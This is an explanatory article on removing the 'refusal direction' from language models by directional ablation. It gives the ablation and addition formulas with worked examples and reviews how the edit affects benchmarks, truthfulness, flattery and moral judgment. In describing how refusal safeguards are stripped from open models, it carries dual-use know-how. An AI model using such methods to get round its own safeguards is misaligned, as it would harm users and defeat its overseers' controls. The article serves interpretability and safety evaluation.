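# Why removing one behavioral direction from a language model affects unrelated abilities

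## What does it mean to remove a behavioral direction from a language model?

Removing a behavioral direction means deleting one component of a language model's internal activity to change how the model behaves. The best-known target is refusal, the tendency to decline harmful requests, which developers train into chat models. Researchers record the model's internal activity as numbers for harmful and harmless requests, find the direction along which the two sets of numbers differ, and erase the component along that direction. The model then refuses far less often. Interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks produce their outputs, use this method to learn how a model stores a behavior. Other people use it only to get a chatbot that doesn't refuse. In both cases, it matters how much the removal changes other behaviors or abilities. Such changes are called off-target effects.

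### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. Most current models are transformers, which are neural networks made of a stack of layers. The model first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, which each layer then revises in turn. Within a layer, attention moves information between tokens, so that the vector for "bank" can reflect the word "river" earlier in the sentence. A feed-forward network then processes each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token.

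A transformer keeps a running vector for each token, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. Every layer reads from this vector and adds to it, so at any depth it is the sum of the token's original vector and everything the earlier layers have added. The value of that sum for one token at one layer is an activation.

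The stream is a sum, so whatever a layer writes stays there until a later layer cancels it, and an early deletion affects everything downstream. Elhage and colleagues also point out that the individual coordinates are not special. One could rotate the whole stream, together with the matrices that read from it and write to it, and the model would behave exactly as before. A piece of information in the stream could therefore lie along any direction, and there is no particular reason to expect it to line up with a single coordinate.

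The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, far fewer than the number of neurons that use it. A single feed-forward layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and all the layers share the same stream.

### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input, or of the output the model is about to produce, that the model represents internally. According to the linear representation hypothesis, models represent features as directions in activation space. A direction is a unit vector r, meaning a vector of length one. We measure how strongly an activation x points along r with the dot product r·x, which multiplies the matching coordinates and adds up the results. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses "furriness" as its example. An input about a cat would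 score high on both the furriness direction and a direction for pointy ears, since one vector can have components along many directions at once.

The linear representation hypothesis holds that language models represent concepts as directions in their internal space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) connects its prominence to a 2013 finding about word vectors. The vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman", as though the space contained a gender direction. The survey's later evidence includes a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. When researchers strengthened that feature, the model began writing about the bridge.

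The survey also describes cases where the hypothesis fails. Some models represent the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction can capture. Researchers found linear representations for relations that appear often in text, such as country and capital, but none for rarer ones, such as company and chief executive. The strong version of the hypothesis, that every feature is a direction, therefore looks false. The weak version, that some features are directions, has plenty of support, but Lee and colleagues object that it is hard to falsify and that a result for one model, layer and dataset need not hold for another. Finding a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge doesn't show that refusal is also a direction, so researchers have to test refusal separately.

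In one case from the survey, researchers used a linear classifier to try to read the color of each stone from the activations of a model that had learned from records of the board game Othello. The classifier was right only 62 to 75% of the time when they looked for black versus white, but 99% of the time when they looked for "my stone" versus "your stone". The model already represented the information along a direction, but the researchers had started with the wrong description of it.

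### Finding a direction, deleting it, adding it

Researchers usually estimate a direction with difference-in-means. They average the model's activations on one set of prompts, average them on another set, and subtract one average from the other. Real activations have thousands of coordinates, but an example with two is enough to show the arithmetic.

Suppose two harmful requests produce the activations (4, 6) and (6, 4), with mean (5, 5), and two harmless requests produce (1, 2) and (3, 0), with mean (2, 1). The difference between the means is (3, 4), which has length √(3² + 4²) = 5. Dividing by this length gives the direction r = (0.6, 0.8). The direction reflects whatever distinguishes the two sets of prompts on average. Researchers call it the refusal direction, although no step of the calculation refers to refusal.

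Directional ablation sets an activation's component along r to zero:

x′ = x − r(r·x)

For a new activation x = (7, 1), the component along r is 0.6 × 7 + 0.8 × 1 = 5. Subtracting 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4) leaves x′ = (4, −3), whose component along r is 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × (−3) = 0.

A very different activation, (1, −7), has a component of −5 along r. Removing that component means adding (3, 4), which again gives (4, −3). The two activations were ten units apart before ablation and are identical after it. Ablation therefore destroys information. If the model was using the difference between the two activations, no later layer can recover that difference from the ablated vector.

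Of all the vectors with no component along r, x′ is the closest to x. A feature along (0.8, −0.6) reads 5 both before and after the edit, because that direction is orthogonal to r (at a right angle, so the dot product of the two directions is zero). But the first coordinate of the activation fell from 7 to 4. If the model kept an unrelated feature along that axis, the next layer would receive 4 instead of 7. The edit's selectivity therefore depends on the angles between r and the other directions the model uses, and *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that feature directions are rarely perfectly orthogonal in practice.

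Activation addition adds a fixed multiple of the direction, whatever the input:

x′ = x + αr

The researcher chooses the number α. Its size sets how far the activation moves along r, and its sign sets which way. With α = 5, the activation (7, 1) becomes (10, 5), and its component along r rises from 5 to 10. The same α moves the example's harmless mean, (2, 1), to the harmful mean, (5, 5). Every activation moves the same distance in the same direction, so the distances between activations don't change.

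A negative α subtracts a fixed amount of r from any activation, while ablation removes only the component the activation has along r. The two give the same result for (7, 1), where α = −5 gives (4, −3) as before. But (4, −3) has no component along r, so ablation would leave it unchanged, while α = −5 would move it to (1, −7).

*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) introduced activation addition, which adds a vector to a model's activations. In one example, the vector was the activations for the prompt "Love" minus those for "Hate". Given the opening "I hate you because", the unmodified model continued with an insult. With the vector added, it called the other person beautiful. Researchers now use "steering" for any change to activations during a run that is meant to alter behavior, including ablation and addition.

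The ablation can also be made permanent by editing the model's weights. This edit is informally called abliteration, a blend of "ablation" and "obliteration." *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration* (2026) credits the term to an author writing as FailSpy.

### The refusal direction

Most of the later work followed from a finding by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied 13 chat models with openly available weights from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3), ranging from 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters (the numbers set during training). In each model, they took the difference in means between harmful and harmless instructions and chose a single direction.

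The unmodified models refused almost all of 100 harmful instructions, and ablating the direction sharply reduced refusals. On 100 harmless instructions, the unmodified models typically complied, and adding the direction made them refuse. For example, Gemma 7B with the direction added refused to list three physical benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous.

The experiment needs both ablation and addition. Ablation alone would prove little, because a model reduced to producing gibberish also stops refusing. Addition alone would show that the direction can trigger refusal, but not whether ordinary refusals depend on it. Arditi and colleagues conclude from the two results together that the direction is necessary and sufficient for refusal, which is what they mean by "mediated". In this sense, a refusal direction is any direction whose removal makes a chat model refuse less and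 whose addition makes it refuse more.

That definition covers what the direction does, but Arditi and colleagues write that its meaning remains unclear. It might stand for "harm" or "danger", or it might have no simple interpretation. The Othello work raised the same problem, but nobody has yet found a description that fits this direction. Arditi and colleagues also present their work as an existence proof, say their extraction method is probably not the best one, and warn that the result may not carry over to larger or proprietary models. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) has since called the "single" direction into question, reporting several geometrically distinct refusal directions that share a common component.

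### Measuring what else changed

Counting refusals cannot reveal effects on other abilities. Arditi and colleagues counted them largely by searching the output for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", and they acknowledge that this does not establish whether the rest of the text is coherent. Researchers look for damage elsewhere by giving the model the same tests before and after the change. They commonly use three tests and one statistic.

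Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced MMLU in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020). It is a set of 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Each question has four options, so guessing earns about 25%. In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026), Paquin and Jain analyzed the answers of 1,000 open models and concluded that the total score mainly reflects the retrieval of facts, though people often read it as a measure of general ability. A steady MMLU score after ablation is decent evidence that the model kept its knowledge, and weaker evidence about its reasoning. The test no longer separates the best models, several of which score above 90%, but that matters less when comparing a model with its own altered copy.

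*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. An error in one step usually makes the final answer wrong, so the test can reveal small disturbances that a four-option multiple-choice question would hide.

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) has 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. When the model writes its own answers, "No comment" counts as truthful because it asserts nothing false. If the score falls after a refusal direction is removed, the model may therefore have only stopped declining to answer, without forgetting anything. A multiple-choice version avoids this problem by comparing the probabilities that the model assigns to true and false answers.

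KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Here it compares the model's next-token predictions before and after the direction is removed. If P(t) is the original probability of token t and Q(t) is the new one, the divergence is the sum over all tokens of P(t) × log(P(t)/Q(t)). It is zero when the predictions are identical. If the original model gives two tokens a probability of 50% each and the altered model gives them 75% and 25%, the divergence is about 0.14 with natural logarithms.

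KL divergence compares whole predictions, so it can detect shifts that never change a test answer. Arditi and colleagues used it on harmless prompts to screen out directions whose removal disturbed ordinary behavior. *From Latents to Wires* (2026) treats a low value on such prompts as showing that "the direction carries nothing else the model needs". That is a broad conclusion to draw from next-token predictions on a limited set of prompts. Removing a direction might barely change the first word of a reply but have a larger effect several sentences later, or on a kind of request the prompts didn't include.

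*Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) summarizes how people advertise the procedure as "remove refusal, change nothing else". Each ablation removes one component of an activation that may have thousands. But the later layers were trained on activations that included that component, and no formula can tell us what they used it for, so the deletion may be less selective than the small change suggests.

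## How much do general abilities suffer when the refusal direction is removed?

Ordinary chat models lose little or no accuracy on standard tests of knowledge and short arithmetic when the refusal direction is removed. Reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer, have lost considerably more on harder problems. The two sets of results differ in the tests used, the directions removed and, mostly, the models, so it isn't clear which difference explains the larger loss.

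### Small changes on standard tests

Arditi and colleagues tested their models before and after ablation on MMLU, GSM8K and ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions from school exams. In the largest model of each family, these scores changed by at most about 1.5 points. Nearly all the results lay within the 99% confidence interval of the original score. Only scores on TruthfulQA, another benchmark, fell consistently.

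Such an interval rules out more when the benchmark has more questions. If a model answers a fraction p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is roughly how much the score would typically vary with a new set of similar questions. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so a model that solves half of them has a standard error of √(0.25/1319), or 1.4 percentage points. A 99% interval extends 2.58 standard errors in each direction, or about 3.5 points. For MMLU, which has about 14,000 test questions, the interval extends only about 1 point in each direction.

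A model could therefore lose 3 points on GSM8K and still fall within its interval. The results are good evidence against a large loss of factual knowledge and somewhat weaker evidence against a modest loss in arithmetic. The same thing happened in five model families, so a large general loss is unlikely, at least for directions chosen as carefully as these.

### Removing a random direction for comparison

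If a model loses two points on a test after ablation, the refusal direction may have carried something the model needed for that test. Or deleting any direction from every layer may do a little damage, in which case the loss would not be specific to refusal. Researchers can distinguish these possibilities by deleting a random direction from the same model and giving it the same test.

Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, made this comparison on six models of 8 to 32 billion parameters, using 1,000 MMLU questions. The table shows the percentage each original model answered correctly and how many points its score changed after each deletion.

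| Model | Original score | Change without refusal direction | Change without random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.7 | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 69.4 | +0.7 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 64.8 | +0.4 | −0.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 71.2 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.4 | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 74.7 | −2.1 | +0.1 |

Removing the refusal direction lowered scores by at most 2.1 points (Qwen3-32B), while removing a random direction lowered them by at most 0.6 points (Qwen3-14B). Four of the six models scored slightly higher without their refusal direction. Ablation is unlikely to have improved their knowledge, so most of these changes are probably noise.

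The 2.1-point loss could be noise too. If we treat the two scores as independent, their difference has a standard error of about 2 points. But both versions of Qwen3-32B answered the same questions, so we could learn more by counting the answers that changed. If 21 answers went from right to wrong and none went the other way, the loss would almost certainly be real. The total scores would be the same if 110 answers went from right to wrong and 89 from wrong to right, but then the loss could well be chance.

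Deleting a random direction is also a weak control, because it usually removes less of an activation than deleting the refusal direction does. In a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, the component of an activation along a random direction is typically about 1/64 of the activation's length, or 1.6%. The component along the refusal direction is usually larger, since researchers pick that direction because activations differ along it. The five models with almost no loss are therefore more impressive, since they probably lost a larger component than the random deletion removed and did just as well. The Qwen3-32B result is harder to interpret, because even if the loss is real, it may be due to how much the ablation deleted and have no special connection to refusal. A stricter control would delete a direction that activations vary along just as much but that has no effect on refusal.

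Nguyen and colleagues used a narrow test that allowed each model four tokens for its answer and took the first A, B, C or D that appeared. A model can't reason through a problem in four tokens, so the scores mostly reflect what it can recall immediately. They may also reflect how well it follows the answer format, since the unmodified Qwen3-14B scored below the smaller Qwen3-8B.

*Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) reports MMLU scores for models that had several refusal directions removed and could reason at full length before answering. Qwen3-8B kept its score, but Qwen3-14B's score fell, which the paper explains only as a possible limitation of the method. Qwen3-14B had gained 0.4 points in the four-token test. Because the two experiments differed in the number of directions removed as well as the length of reasoning, they can't show whether the damage appears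 only when the model reasons at length.

### Larger losses in reasoning models

*Adversarial Manipulation of Reasoning Models using Internal Representations* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) studied refusal in one reasoning model. A 2026 revision, retitled *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, covers four models of 7 to 20 billion parameters. DeepSeek trained two of them to imitate its larger reasoning model, R1. The other two are Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B.

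The revision includes three tests that are much harder than GSM8K. AIME 2025 has 30 problems from an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students. GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, written to be hard to answer even with a web search. BBEH Mini has 460 varied reasoning puzzles.

The ablated model did worse in ten of the twelve comparisons (four models on three tests), typically by 5 to 30% in relative terms. A relative loss of 20% would take a model from 50% correct to 40%, a fall of 10 points. The largest loss in the random-direction comparison was 2.1 points, for Qwen3-32B, which is under 3% in relative terms.

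Yamaguchi and colleagues found that removing the refusal direction harmed reasoning, and they suggest that this direction is partly entangled with the model's representation of general abilities. That conclusion is premature because they don't report a random-direction control, so any other deletion of similar size might have done the same harm. Removing a random direction barely affected four-token answers in the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, but it might still disrupt a chain of reasoning thousands of tokens long.

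Large losses can occur on easier problems too. Young (2025) compared public refusal-removal tools in *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* and found GSM8K changes ranging from a gain of 1.5 points to a loss of nearly 19. The scores' standard errors were below 1.4 points, so chance can't explain a loss of that size. The small changes that Arditi and colleagues found therefore don't guarantee that every way of removing refusal preserves general abilities.

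### How large a change can a 30-question test detect?

AIME 2025 is so short that luck has a large effect on the score. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each of the 30 problems. It will solve 15 on average, with a standard deviation of √(30 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 2.7 problems. If we run the unaltered model twice, the difference between its two scores has a standard deviation of √2 × 2.7 = 3.9 problems. A difference is significant at the usual 5% level only if it exceeds 1.96 × 3.9 = 7.6 problems, so the ablated model would have to fall from 15 correct answers to 7 or fewer.

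A 20% relative loss would lower a score of 15 only to 12. The score would drop at least that much between two runs of the same unaltered model about a quarter of the time.

Comparing the two versions problem by problem can help. Suppose ablation turned six right answers into wrong ones and no wrong answers into right ones. If each change were equally likely to go either way by chance, the probability of all six going the same way would be 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%. With five changed answers it would be about 6%, above the 5% threshold. So even in this very favorable case, the model has to lose six problems, or 20 percentage points, for the drop to be statistically significant. For a model that started with 15 correct answers, that is a relative loss of 40%, more than the typical range that Yamaguchi and colleagues report.

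Researchers can run each version many times and average the scores, which reduces the effect of chance in any single run. The average still depends on which 30 problems the competition included.

The next table shows the results of the simpler calculation, which treats the two scores as independent, for all the tests discussed so far except ARC and TruthfulQA. The calculation assumes that the model initially answers 50% of the questions correctly.

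| Test | Questions | Smallest significant change, in points |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, full test set | about 14,000 | 1.2 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 3.8 |
| MMLU, sample used by Nguyen and colleagues | 1,000 | 4.4 |
| BBEH Mini | 460 | 6.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 9.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 25 |

If a model starts at 50% on GPQA Diamond, a single comparison can establish a relative loss only if the loss is about 20% or more. Much of the reported 5 to 30% range is below that.

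Noise is still a poor explanation for the whole pattern, because it should raise scores about as often as it lowers them. If ablation had no effect, ten or more losses in twelve comparisons would occur only about 2% of the time. That figure is probably somewhat too low, because each model was scored on three tests with the same edit, and its three results may rise or fall together. It is reasonable to conclude that ablation harmed these models' reasoning, but the size of the loss on any one test is very uncertain.

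### Why might reasoning models lose more?

The choice of model can't be the whole explanation, because researchers have tested Qwen3-8B on both MMLU and the harder reasoning tests. After the refusal direction was removed, its score rose 0.7 points on MMLU with four-token answers and held steady on MMLU with full reasoning. Yamaguchi and colleagues ran three tests on each model and found losses in all but two of the twelve comparisons, so Qwen3-8B must have scored lower on at least one of them. The same model can apparently keep its score on one test and do worse on another, unless that loss was noise.

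One possible reason is that small errors compound over a long chain of reasoning. Suppose a problem takes 50 steps, any mistake spoils the answer, and the model gets each step right 99% of the time. It will solve 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 61% of such problems. If ablation lowers its accuracy per step to 98.5%, it will solve only 47%, a loss of nearly 14 points, or 22% in relative terms. On an eight-step problem, the longest kind in GSM8K, the same change would lower the score from 92% to 89%. Arditi and colleagues could easily have missed a loss that small.

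The calculation probably overstates the effect, since reasoning models often check their work and correct mistakes. Young also proposes that disturbances cascade in this way, but doesn't test it. The MMLU results with full reasoning come closer to a test, but one Qwen3 model's score held steady while the other's dropped. MMLU also mainly tests recall, so even a model that reasons at length may have few steps to get wrong. A direct test would compare the ablated model with the original on the same problems, using both short and long reasoning, to see whether the gap grows with length.

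Ablation might also stop a model from finishing its answer. A benchmark normally counts an unfinished answer as wrong, even if the reasoning was sound. Yamaguchi and colleagues measured how often outputs ran past the length limit on harmful prompts that all four models ordinarily refuse. Removing the direction they later used for the ability tests raised the share of unfinished outputs by 0.6 to 2.3 percentage points, depending on the model. If the increase was similar on the benchmarks, it explains only a small part of the larger losses. The increase might be greater on competition mathematics, where the reasoning is already longer.

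The studies also took their directions from different tokens. Arditi and colleagues used activations from the end of the prompt. For the ability tests, Yamaguchi and colleagues used activations averaged over the model's written reasoning. Directions from these two sources generally overlapped little, so the two ablations removed largely different things. A direction taken from the reasoning could plausibly carry more of what the model needs to reason.

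This explanation has been partly tested. GPT-OSS-20B left 39.9% of its outputs unfinished when the ablated direction came from the end of the prompt, 4.1% when it came from the model's reasoning, and 2.4% with no ablation. Some outputs repeated themselves endlessly or turned into gibberish. In the other three models, ablating the direction from the reasoning left slightly more outputs unfinished, but never more than 2.7%. In the 2025 version of the paper, ablating a direction taken from the user's prompt made one of the DeepSeek models entirely incoherent.

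The source of a direction clearly affects the damage, but neither the reasoning nor the end of the prompt was the safer source in every model. The two directions also came from different depths of each model, which may explain some of the difference. Yamaguchi and colleagues ran the ability tests only with the direction from the reasoning, so we can't tell from their results whether the direction from the end of the prompt would have preserved more of the scores. *A Case Study of How Intuition and Reasoning Interact in Language Models* adds some indirect support from steering the larger GPT-OSS-120B. It distinguishes three directions related to refusal, and steering strongly along the one for harmfulness reduced the model's abilities.

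The studies also screened their candidate directions differently. Arditi and colleagues screened theirs by KL divergence on harmless prompts, so their small losses are partly a result of selection. Yamaguchi and colleagues screened for a high proportion of coherent, complete outputs. A coherent, complete solution can still contain an algebra mistake, so this screen could let through a direction whose removal harms reasoning. The KL divergence screen might miss the same mistake. None of these studies compares the two screens on the same model and tests, so the effect of screening is untested.

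## What changes besides test scores?

Removing the refusal direction can change how truthfully a model answers, how much it flatters users, how it judges moral questions and how optimistic its forecasts are, even when its scores for knowledge and arithmetic barely move. These changes are harder to interpret than a lost ability. For example, if a model stops adding warnings to its answers, that may be part of the intended effect, because a warning is much like a mild refusal. Tasks unrelated to refusal give clearer evidence of side effects.

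### Why do TruthfulQA scores fall?

Arditi and colleagues found a consistent loss on only one benchmark, TruthfulQA. Scores fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points in the largest model of each family and by 1.0 to 5.9 points across all 13 models.

Most of these losses are too small to establish individually. With 817 questions, the difference between two independent scores would have to be almost 5 points to be statistically significant. But all 13 scores fell, and if ablation had no effect, they would all move in the same direction only 2 × (1/2)¹³ of the time, or about 0.02%. That calculation assumes the models are independent, but models in the same family have similar training. If we count each of the five families only once, the probability is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6%. The right figure is between these two, so the drop is probably real.

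Arditi and colleagues suggest that removing the refusal direction lowers TruthfulQA scores because many of the benchmark's questions are close to topics that models refuse to discuss. Its categories include conspiracies, misinformation and stereotypes, which developers train chat models to handle carefully. A model may use the refusal direction to produce guarded answers as well as outright refusals. Without it, the model might repeat a conspiracy theory that it would otherwise have qualified or rejected.

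If this explanation is right, the loss should be large on questions about conspiracies and close to zero on harmless ones, such as the one about cracking your knuckles. An equal loss on both would suggest broader damage. Researchers have reduced the loss by fitting the direction differently, so at least part of it depends on which direction they remove.

In *Behind Harmful Compliance*, Kabir and Tiganj (2026) tested ablation on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Ablation had moderate effects on tests of truthfulness, bias and ethics, and these effects differed between the two models. Scores on five tests of science and common sense changed much less, by at most 1.2 points. All five fell slightly for Qwen and rose slightly for Llama.

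### Has the model lost the truth or stopped stating it?

Ablation may lower a model's TruthfulQA score either by erasing information the model needs to tell true statements from false ones, or by changing its answers while leaving that information intact. The answers look the same in both cases, so researchers also need a measurement from inside the model to tell which occurred.

Researchers can check whether a model still has information after ablation by using a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from the model's activations, like the one that read stone colors from the Othello model. To build a probe for truth, they record activations while the model processes statements they know to be true or false. They fit the probe to some of the statements and test it on the rest, both before and after ablation. If the probe's accuracy falls along with the model's score, the model has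 probably lost information. If only the score falls, the information is still present, but the model uses it differently.

An unreviewed LessWrong post, *What abliteration actually costs and why KL won't tell you*, describes this comparison for TruthfulQA.

Steady probe accuracy after ablation can show that information is still available, but not that the model relies on it. A linear probe computes a dot product w·x, where w is the probe's direction and x is the model's activation. Removing the unit direction r changes the reading to w·x − (w·r)(r·x). If w is orthogonal to r, the second term is zero, so the reading can't change at that point in the model, even if the model's behavior does. The model may also represent the same information in several places, so a probe refitted after ablation may pick up a copy that the later layers never use.

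A probe fitted before ablation may fail afterwards even though the information is still present, because later layers now represent it along another direction. Researchers can check for this by testing both the old probe and one fitted after ablation. If only the old probe fails, ablation changed how the information is represented but didn't remove it.

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compared a probe's results with the model's behavior on moral content instead of truth, using the open model OLMo-3-7B. After ablation, the probe still had perfect accuracy, and the model's moral judgment barely changed (0.73 versus 0.75).

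The behavioral result is more informative here than the probe result. The probe had scored 100% at all 25 stages of training that Reblitz-Richardson examined, and on a task that easy, the moral representation could get considerably worse before the probe made a mistake.

### Measuring many behaviors at once

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) measured off-target effects much more broadly in *SteeringSafety*. Their benchmark uses 18 datasets to cover nine areas: refusal, two kinds of bias, two kinds of hallucination (false or unsupported statements), social behavior, reasoning, honesty and factual accuracy, and moral and political judgment. They tested Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

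Researchers compared five steering methods. The first is directional ablation with a difference-in-means direction. The second is a variant that sets the component along r to its average on the contrasting prompts instead of to zero. For refusal, the contrasting prompts are harmless requests. In the earlier example with two coordinates, the harmless mean (2, 1) has a component of 2 along r, so the variant would change the activation (7, 1) to (5.2, −1.4), while ordinary ablation would change it to (4, −3). The other three methods are forms of activation addition.

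Siu and colleagues used each method to weaken refusal, and separately to reduce each kind of bias and hallucination. Each time, they measured what happened in all the other areas. They call the unintended change "entanglement" and compute it as

entanglement = √(average of (score after steering − score before)²)

Squaring stops gains and losses from canceling out. If four scores change by +10, −10, 0 and 0 points, the average change is zero but the entanglement is √(200/4), or about 7 points. Squaring also gives large changes more weight. One 20-point change among four scores gives an entanglement of 10, while four 5-point changes give 5.

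The next table shows the results for steering against refusal, averaged over models and methods. The last column gives the share of the squared change that came from scores getting worse. It leaves out political views, since a shift left or right is neither better nor worse.

| Area | What the tests measure | Entanglement, in points | Harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social behavior | Flattering agreement, claims to be human-like, attempts to befriend the user, favoring certain brands | 12.9 | 99% |
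| Moral judgment | Short everyday dilemmas | 9.7 | 92% |
| Honesty and factual accuracy | TruthfulQA; rewording an opinion without altering its meaning | 6.6 | 30% |
| Hallucination | Contradicting a given text, or making up facts | 3.2 | 72% |
| Bias | Stereotypes and toxic statements about groups | 2.8 | 88% |
| Reasoning | Multiple-choice science and expert questions | 0.9 | 93% |

Social behavior changed about 14 times as much as reasoning. Refusal steering also affected social behavior more than any other area in two smaller Qwen models. Steering against bias or hallucination changed social behavior by only about 4 points, so not all steering affects it this much.

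Siu and colleagues' reasoning result comes from multiple-choice questions with one token allowed per answer, so the models could not reason in writing. The result agrees with the small MMLU changes that Nguyen and colleagues found with four-token answers, but it doesn't rule out the larger losses that Yamaguchi and colleagues found when models reasoned at length. Siu and colleagues also tested reasoning about long documents, where no score changed by more than 6.1 points. But Llama-3.1-8B answered only 26% of those questions correctly before any steering, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so its score had almost no room to fall.

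The social results also have weaknesses. Each behavior had only about 110 test prompts, and another model, GPT-4o, judged the responses. Its agreement with human judges was good but not excellent, and Siu and colleagues describe these results as indicative trends. A small disturbance could also flip many borderline responses at random. If 20 of 110 responses flipped, the score would typically change by √20 ≈ 4.5 responses, or about 4 points. This would count as entanglement whether the score rose or fell, because the measure squares the change.

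Random flips can't explain the harmful share, though, because they would put it near 50% and it was 99%. Something about weakening refusal made these models consistently more likely to flatter users or present themselves as human-like.

The explanation for TruthfulQA might apply here too. When a lonely user asks a chatbot to be a friend, a typical chat model declines part of the request by replying that it is an AI and has no feelings. If these disclaimers depend on the refusal direction, ablating it would remove them, and the judge would record more claims to be human-like and more attempts at friendship. Flattering agreement could increase for a similar reason, since contradicting users also withholds what they asked for. Siu and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and it doesn't fit brand bias well.

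The averages may also understate the effect of a successful ablation. They include many interventions that hardly worked, since the three methods based on addition mostly had little effect on refusal. If those three had no effect on social behavior either, the two forms of ablation would have to change it by 12.9/√(2/5), or about 20 points, to produce the reported average.

Honesty and factual accuracy is the only area where most of the change was an improvement. The figure for this area combines TruthfulQA with a test of whether a model alters an opinion when a user asks it to reword the text. Because the two are combined, we can't tell whether TruthfulQA scores fell, as they did for Arditi and colleagues, while the models became better at rewording opinions faithfully.

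Steering behaviors other than refusal can also have unexpected effects. Steering against hallucination made Gemma-2-2B agree more with left-leaning opinions, by up to 28%, and Llama-3.1-8B agree more with right-leaning ones, by up to 25%. In Llama, two methods that improved moral judgment also increased bias. Across all the experiments that steered refusal, hallucination or bias, 515 off-target scores got worse, 343 got better and 132 stayed the same. The harmful changes made up 60% of all changes but 84% of the sum of squared changes, because they tended to be larger. Siu and colleagues reduced these effects by screening directions or steering only on some prompts, but neither step eliminated them.

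### Moral judgment and recognizing harm

The effect on moral judgment depended heavily on the model. Weakening refusal severely lowered Llama-3.1-8B's scores on the moral dilemmas but barely affected Qwen2.5-7B's. The same was true of explicit bias, which Siu and colleagues measured by whether a model agrees with toxic statements. Removing the refusal direction therefore doesn't necessarily make a model more toxic or worse at moral judgment.

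Siu and colleagues report losses of up to 26 points in moral judgment, but some of that may come from answers in the wrong format, which their scoring counts as incorrect. Over 25 experiments, Llama gave 644 such answers to the dilemmas, about 3% of the total. A 26-point loss on the 750 test dilemmas is 195 answers. The invalid answers could account for much of that loss if they were concentrated in the refusal experiments, but little of it if they were spread evenly, at about 26 per experiment.

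Kabir and Tiganj studied a related ability in the same two base models. They asked each model to judge harmful requests instead of carrying them out. Each model rated how far a request violated safety policy, how strongly a safe assistant should refuse it, and how much usable harmful guidance it sought. The ablated Llama model's judgments stayed close to the original's, while the ablated Qwen model's became noticeably worse.

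This reverses the pattern for moral dilemmas, where Llama did worse and Qwen held steady. The two studies used different directions and different tests, so the contradiction may have more than one cause. Still, it's a good reason not to call either model robust based on one test, since a model can recognize a dangerous request but misjudge an everyday dilemma, or the other way around.

The ablated Llama model may still act on its recognition of harm. Kabir and Tiganj also told the models to reflect on safety standards before answering, which reduced harmful compliance in both ablated models, more so in Llama. At least in Llama, ablation seems to have left much of the recognition in place but stopped it from automatically leading to refusal. The instruction may have given the model another way to use that recognition. But the model could also have been simply obeying a cautious instruction,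 so the experiment doesn't establish this explanation.

Reblitz-Richardson found that refusal in OLMo-3 mostly depends on whether a request seems harmful, whereas in Llama-3.1-8B it draws on broader moral content. This difference might help explain why ablation left OLMo's moral judgment almost intact but, in separate experiments by Siu and colleagues, damaged Llama's. However, moral content could influence refusal without depending on it, in which case removing refusal would not harm moral judgment. Two models are also too few to establish a pattern.

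### A task with nothing to refuse

Questions about conspiracies, friendship and morality are so closely related to refusal that a change in the answers is hard to classify. Fafuła used a task that models have no reason to refuse. Each model played the research director of an investment fund and predicted whether a stock would rise or fall, based on a fixed set of analysts' briefs and the transcript of a debate about the stock.

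Fafuła tested the original and ablated versions of two models, Gemma-4-26B and Qwen3-30B, on 60 companies on the Warsaw Stock Exchange. Each version made five predictions per company each week over 18 weeks, for a total of 21,600 predictions across all four versions. The original models made 10,800 of these and never refused.

Weekly stock movements are nearly unpredictable, so a consistent difference between two models with the same information reflects their inclinations more than their skill. The table shows how each model's ablated version differed from the original, with 95% confidence intervals in parentheses.

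| Measure | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions that the stock would rise, in points | +12.2 (8.5 to 16.0) | +7.4 (5.0 to 9.7) |
| Stated confidence, from 0 to 1 | −0.008 (−0.010 to −0.006) | +0.109 (0.097 to 0.120) |
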